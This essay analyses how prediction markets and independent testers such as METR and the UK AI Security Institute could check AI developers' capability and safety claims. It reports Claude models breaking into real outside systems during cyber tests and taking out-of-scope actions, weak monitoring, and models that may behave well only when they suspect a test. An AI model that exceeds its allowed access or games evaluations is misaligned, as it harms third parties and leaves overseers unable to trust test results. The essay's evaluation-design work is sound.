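Smaller incidents have already happened. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into other organisations' real computer systems on three occasions during cybersecurity tests. Because of a configuration error, the models had wrongly been told that they were in a simulation without internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company found these cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August it found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that the search had missed. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

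The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported another case on 4 August. In 9 of its 43 test runs, Claude Mythos 5 took actions that were outside the test's scope and affected real people and organisations. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute had deliberately left internet access on and had turned off the cyber safeguards that customers get.

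No published event study appears to measure how share prices respond to AI safety incidents. Borri and colleagues studied 65 model releases. The incidents above can't be used to measure the response of Anthropic's own share price, because its shares did not start trading until November.

The January incident also shows how a forecast question on safety could settle wrongly. Suppose a platform had asked whether a Claude model would break into a real system by 30 June 2026. Anthropic itself didn't know about the January case at the end of June, so the organiser would probably have settled the question as No, and the most trusting forecasters would have earned the best scores. Counting incidents by the date of disclosure avoids that mistake, but the question would then partly measure how hard each company searches and how much it admits, because a company that searches 481 million transcripts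 will find more incidents than one that doesn't look.

A contract's wording also affects how easily it can be settled. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) repeats a critic's complaint that Anthropic told Congress the break-ins were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", a position it later walked back. Traders would have disputed the outcome of a contract on whether Claude had shown misaligned goals, but not of one on whether it had gained unauthorised access.

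### What insurers' terms reveal

An insurer loses money when harm happens, so its prices could in principle be a good signal of risk. If an insurer charged $20,000 a year for $1 million of cover against harm from a named model, and kept 40% for costs and profit, it would be expecting $12,000 a year in claims, which implies about a 1.2% chance of losing the full million. An insurer that charged different premiums for two developers' models would be comparing their safety with its own money at stake.

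So far, insurers have mostly produced exclusions. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced an exclusion for generative AI in general liability policies, the basic cover that most businesses buy. Carrier Management (2026) describes one version, which removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury. Fenwick, a law firm, notes that policies used to cover many AI risks by not mentioning them, and that insurers now exclude those risks more often than they agree to cover them.

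An insurer may exclude generative AI because it considers the technology dangerous, because it has too little history to estimate the risk, or because one fault in a popular model could bring thousands of claims at once. The exclusion applies to generative AI in general, so it doesn't distinguish developers whose safety claims are sound from those that exaggerate. It is also optional. A lawyer quoted by Insurance Journal (2026) expected rapid adoption but said in July that nobody yet knew how broad the exclusions would be.

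Directors' and officers' insurance, which protects a company's leaders against claims about how they ran it, is more closely related to overstatement. Jones Day (2026), another law firm, says it may cover lawsuits and investigations over exaggerated AI capabilities. If it does, the insurer has a direct reason to find out whether the company exaggerates. However, the premium also covers everything else directors might be sued over, and companies seldom publish it.

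### The warnings in Anthropic's prospectus

Companies that sell shares to the American public must list the risks to investors. In *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, Ortutay (2026) counted 93 pages of risks in Anthropic's 335-page filing, compared with 38 in SpaceX's. In *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Nolan (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

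These warnings are poor evidence of how dangerous Anthropic thinks its models are. Lawyers have good reason to include every conceivable risk, since investors can hardly complain later about risks the company disclosed. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, put the risk section at about 69,800 words, far more than Meta's 15,600. But the risk section for Quantinuum, whose quantum computers pose no obvious threat to civilisation, ran to 50,400.

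Readers also disagreed about the tone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought that the filing downplayed the danger "quite a lot" and mentioned existential risk only briefly. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that it barely covered risks to everyone else. Those risks get little space because the document's purpose is to describe what could go wrong for shareholders. The warnings included no probabilities, so investors could hardly factor them into the share price. Three weeks later, investors paid more than the planned range for the shares.

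### What METR could see and traders could not

Anthropic makes its fullest safety claim in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. The section on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend, rests on eight claims, with verdicts such as "unlikely", "somewhat unlikely" and "very unlikely". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the 186-page document, notes that the company raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous content.

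Traders can't settle a bet on a claim as vague as "somewhat unlikely". Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies don't make standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify or refute, and that there are no agreed methods for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of the evaluation group METR, drew on Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained evidence the public had not seen. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe and less because of Anthropic's training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would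 detect a higher risk.

Some examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful trader who had read everything published would therefore have been too confident in the monitoring, and adding more traders with the same information would not have corrected the error.

The review was light and based only on the report. Anthropic had the right to veto it but made no redactions. METR also reviewed the sections on automated research, which cover the danger that AI speeds up research so much that catastrophe becomes more likely. In May, METR (2026) criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February report for its small sample and for counting a missing answer as a negative one. METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) in November.

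| METR's review | Did METR agree with Anthropic's risk rating? | Main criticism |
|---|---|---|
| May, automated research | Yes, "very low" | The report's evidence did not establish the conclusion |
| October, misalignment | Yes, as a best guess | The evidence could not confidently rule out misalignment |
| November, automated research | Yes, "low" | The models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold |

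A contract on whether METR would agree with Anthropic's rating would have paid out all three times, but someone who watched only the price would have missed the criticism. A better contract would pay out only if METR found the evidence sufficient, which it did not in May or October.

Even METR can't always publish the evidence for its conclusions. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave it extensive access, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help competitors. Traders could still bet on METR's verdict, but they couldn't check it without that evidence.

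The tester's independence therefore matters. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, too many friends at AI companies and no powers that Anthropic couldn't withdraw. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) acknowledges that its relationships with companies affected its process and judgment calls. The three reviews above are some evidence against the harshest version of this criticism, since each contains something Anthropic presumably didn't want to read.

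### Markets on whether experiments would replicate

The closest precedent for a market in claims comes from social science, where researchers bet between 2012 and 2018 on whether published experiments would give the same result when other scientists repeated them. Anna Dreber and colleagues published the first of these studies in 2015, and in 2018 Colin Camerer and colleagues published one on experiments from *Science* and *Nature*. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled those two studies with two others.

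Each trader first estimated, in a survey, the probability that each finding would replicate. They then received tokens to trade for 10 to 14 days. A contract paid one token if the finding replicated and nothing otherwise. The organisers converted the tokens to money at the end. An automated market maker set the prices using the logarithmic formula described earlier, so nobody had to wait for a trading partner.

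The organisers fixed nearly everything in advance. Traders could read the original paper and the plan for the replication, including its chance of detecting a real effect. A replication succeeded if it found a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original. Gordon and colleagues counted a forecast as correct if it was above 50% for a study that replicated or below 50% for one that didn't.

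| Experiments | Findings | Replicated | Markets correct | Surveys correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology (Dreber and colleagues) | 40 | 38% | 70% | 58% |
| Economics | 18 | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| Psychology, repeated in many laboratories | 24 | 46% | 75% | 67% |
| *Science* and *Nature* (Camerer and colleagues) | 21 | 62% | 86% | 86% |
| All | 103 | 49% | 73% | 66% |

Someone who always predicted failure would have been right about half the time, so the traders knew something. The markets beat the surveys by only seven findings out of 103, all in the two psychology projects.

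The published averages and correlations also allow a rough Brier score. For prices with standard deviation *s*, outcomes with standard deviation *S*, and a correlation *r* between them,

Brier score = *s*² + *S*² − 2 × *r* × *s* × *S* + (average price − share that replicated)²

With *s* = 0.21, *S* = 0.50, *r* = 0.581 and an average price of 0.63, the markets score about 0.19. The surveys score about 0.21, and a flat forecast of 50% scores 0.25.

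Traders were also too trusting. The average price implied that 63% of findings would replicate, 14 percentage points above the actual rate. Subtracting that error from every price would have improved the markets' score to about 0.17, but nobody could have known beforehand how much to subtract. A market meant to detect overstated claims could easily have the same weakness if its traders come from the field that produced the claims.

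Most of these traders had no private evidence about the experiments, but they had detailed papers to criticise. Gordon and colleagues found that the *p*-value in the original paper was related to whether the finding replicated, so some of the useful information was already published. An AI developer's launch page usually gives traders much less detail.

*Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* (Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, 2024) describes a later market that researchers used to help choose which experiments to test. They gave 162 social scientists $50 each to trade on whether 41 online experiments would replicate. The researchers promised to repeat the 12 with the highest final prices, the 12 with the lowest, and two chosen at random from the other 17. Ten of the top 12 replicated, compared with four of the bottom 12. Because there were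 so few experiments, the researchers called this only "suggestive evidence" that prices predicted the outcomes.

Besides adding data, the two random picks gave traders a reason to correct prices in the middle, since nobody could profit from correcting the price of an experiment that had no chance of being tested. The researchers also multiplied the payoffs on the random picks by the inverse of their chance of selection (17/2 = 8.5), so that a trader could expect to gain as much from correcting a price in the middle as from correcting one at either end.

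*Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes* describes another market, on 22 hypotheses in a research programme run by DARPA, the American military's research agency. Neither the market nor a survey predicted the results well. These were new experiments, so traders had no earlier result to inspect. A claim about what a model will do for the economy presents a similar problem, whereas an announced test score is more like a published finding.

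### Designing a contract for an AI claim

The replication markets worked because someone had already promised to run the tests, under rules that everyone could read. An organiser who wanted the same for AI claims would need to settle five things before trading opened:

1. A precise claim, with a number and an allowance for chance.
2. A named tester who is independent of the developer, whose staff may not trade, and a substitute in case the tester withdraws.
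3. The exact model version, software, effort setting and test date. GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 differ by almost 30 points because of the software alone.
4. A subsidy, so that people who study the claim can expect to be paid for it.
5. A random draw to decide which claims the tester examines, with refunds for all other bets.

Testing only a random draw of claims keeps the cost down. If a test costs $20,000 and developers make 50 suitable claims in a quarter, testing all of them would cost $1 million, while testing five would cost $100,000.

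Traders still have a reason to be honest about all 50. Let *d* be the chance that the organiser draws a claim, *q* the price and *p* the probability that the claim passes. Someone who buys one contract gains *p* − *q* on average if the claim is drawn and gets their money back if it isn't, so their expected gain is

*d* × (*p* − *q*)

A buyer's expected gain is positive when the price is too low and negative when it is too high, as in an ordinary market. Drawing only some claims for testing makes the gain or loss smaller but doesn't change its sign, provided a claim's chance of selection doesn't depend on its price. If the organiser tested only claims with low prices, a developer could avoid a test by buying its own contract to raise the price.

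The organiser can make up for the smaller gain by offering a larger subsidy. With the logarithmic market maker and *b* = $10,000, the organiser can lose at most $10,000 × ln 2 ≈ $6,931 on a claim that starts at 50%. Because of refunds, the organiser loses nothing on the 45 undrawn claims, so the total subsidy for the five drawn claims is at most about $34,700 for the quarter.

For example, a trader might be sure that a claim priced at 70% is false. Moving the price down to 10% would require a stake of $19,459 and earn $10,986 if the organiser draws the claim. If the chance of a draw is one in ten, the expected gain is about $1,100. That could pay for a few days of a specialist's time, but not for rerunning an expensive benchmark. The organiser should also make the draw as soon as trading closes, because few people will tie up almost $20,000 for months for a small chance of a profit.

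Another reason to settle a contract on a laboratory test is that a contract that paid when a model did real damage would reward anyone who could provoke the damage.

### A capability example

In June 2026, METR tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no earlier public model had, and METR (2026) concluded that the tasks weren't hard enough to set an upper limit on the model's abilities. Suppose a developer claims its next model can complete 80% of such tasks, and an organiser writes a contract on that claim.

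A contract that paid only for a score of at least 80% would require 31 successes out of 38, which would be unfair because a model with a true success rate of exactly 80% would fall short half the time. With a threshold of 27 successes, that model would pass 94% of the time, while a model with a true rate of 60% would pass only 11% of the time.

The contract could therefore read: "Pays one dollar if METR records at least 27 successes by 31 March when testing the version sold to customers on 1 March, using METR's own standard software and one attempt per task." METR would keep the tasks secret so that the developer couldn't train on them. If a fault made more than three tasks unusable, the organiser would refund everyone.

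Because the threshold allows for chance, the price isn't quite the probability that the claim is true. If 30% of such claims are overstated, and the models behind them have a true rate of 60%, the fair price is 0.7 × 0.94 + 0.3 × 0.11 ≈ 69 cents. If the price falls to 44 cents, traders think there is about a 60% chance that the claim is overstated. Observers could interpret this figure far more directly than a fall in a share price.

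### A safety example

A safety contract needs many more trials, because a good model should rarely fail. Suppose a developer claims that its model goes beyond its instructions in no more than one in 1,000 cybersecurity test runs, and the UK AI Security Institute agrees to check the claim on a simulated network with no internet connection.

The 43 runs it gave Mythos 5 exposed a problem that appeared 21% of the time, but that many runs would be too few to confirm the new claim. Even if all 43 were clean, the true rate could be as high as 6.7% at the 95% confidence level. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes 299 clean runs, and above 0.1% takes almost 3,000.

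With 300 runs, the organiser has to choose how strict to be:

| True rate of violations | Passes if no violations are allowed | Passes if one is allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | 96% |
| 1% | 5% | 20% |
| 21% | Almost never | Almost never |

Allowing no failures in 300 runs would wrongly reject an honest developer about a quarter of the time, while allowing one would pass a fifth of models that are ten times worse than advertised. A contract could reasonably use either threshold if it states these error rates. The rates assume that the runs are independent, so 300 copies of one scenario would be much weaker evidence than 300 different ones.

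The rules must also cover what happens if the developer blocks publication, as Anthropic had the right to do with METR's October review. Suppose 30% of verdicts would be unfavourable and developers veto half of those. If the organiser refunds bets on vetoed reviews, only 15 of every 85 published verdicts will be unfavourable, and contracts that pay $1 for a favourable verdict will trade at about 82 cents when they should trade at 70. Treating a veto as an unfavourable verdict removes the developer's reason to use it, at least in this market.

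The contract's main weakness is that a model may behave differently when it suspects a test. Anthropic's risk report lists this among its limitations, and Cotra warns that training may have taught models only to do well on safety benchmarks. Traders who expected a model to behave well only in tests would still be right to buy Yes, so the price could accurately predict the test result without showing how the model behaves elsewhere. Changing the threshold would not fix this problem, but testers could make it less likely by using scenarios that closely resemble ordinary work.

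A pass would also be weak evidence for the broader claim that catastrophic risk is low. That risk depends on the model's abilities, how often it exceeds its instructions, the developer's monitoring and people's attempts at misuse. Several contracts could cover some of those factors, but nobody can test the whole claim and then pay the winners if it proves false.

### Whether a paid tester makes the market redundant

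One objection is that an organiser who has to pay a tester anyway could publish the results and skip the market. This is mostly right for claims that the tester examines. In the capability example, the contract would give the public a forecast a few weeks before METR gave them the answer, and a customer who can wait a month doesn't need the forecast.

Even without a market, random tests would discourage exaggeration. If an exaggerated claim earns a developer $3 million, and exposure would cost it $50 million, a one-in-ten chance of a test is enough to make exaggerating unprofitable on average.

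The case for the market rests on the other 45 claims, which nobody tests, so a price is better than nothing. Prices can also direct testers to the weakest claims. Of the experiments that Holzmeister and colleagues repeated, 46% failed, so 12 chosen at random from that group would have included between five and six failures on average. Of the 12 with the lowest-priced contracts, eight failed. An organiser could spend most of its budget testing low-priced claims and, as Holzmeister and colleagues did, choose a few others at random, with larger payoffs on the claims that were less likely to be chosen.

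But a survey might do nearly as well for less money. In the pooled replication data, prices and survey answers had a correlation of about 0.85, and the surveys' Brier score was only slightly worse. A survey needs no subsidy and gives nobody a reason to manipulate it for profit. Statistical models may also be a serious alternative. *Probabilistic forecasting of replication studies* used them to forecast some of the same replications, with the market prices as a benchmark.

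The replication studies may understate what a market can add, however. Gordon and colleagues compared the prices with survey answers from the same people who traded, so the studies could not measure the benefit of attracting people an organiser wouldn't know to survey, such as a customer who has spent weeks watching the model fail. That benefit doesn't help much with safety claims, because the most useful evidence is inside the company and employees can't lawfully trade on it.

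An organiser could run a survey and a market side by side to see which predicts better, but the comparison would take a long time. The replication markets beat the surveys by roughly 0.014 on the Brier score. If the difference between the two scores varies by about 0.1 from claim to claim, an organiser would need around 400 tested claims to have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.014 gap, which would take 20 years at five tests a quarter.
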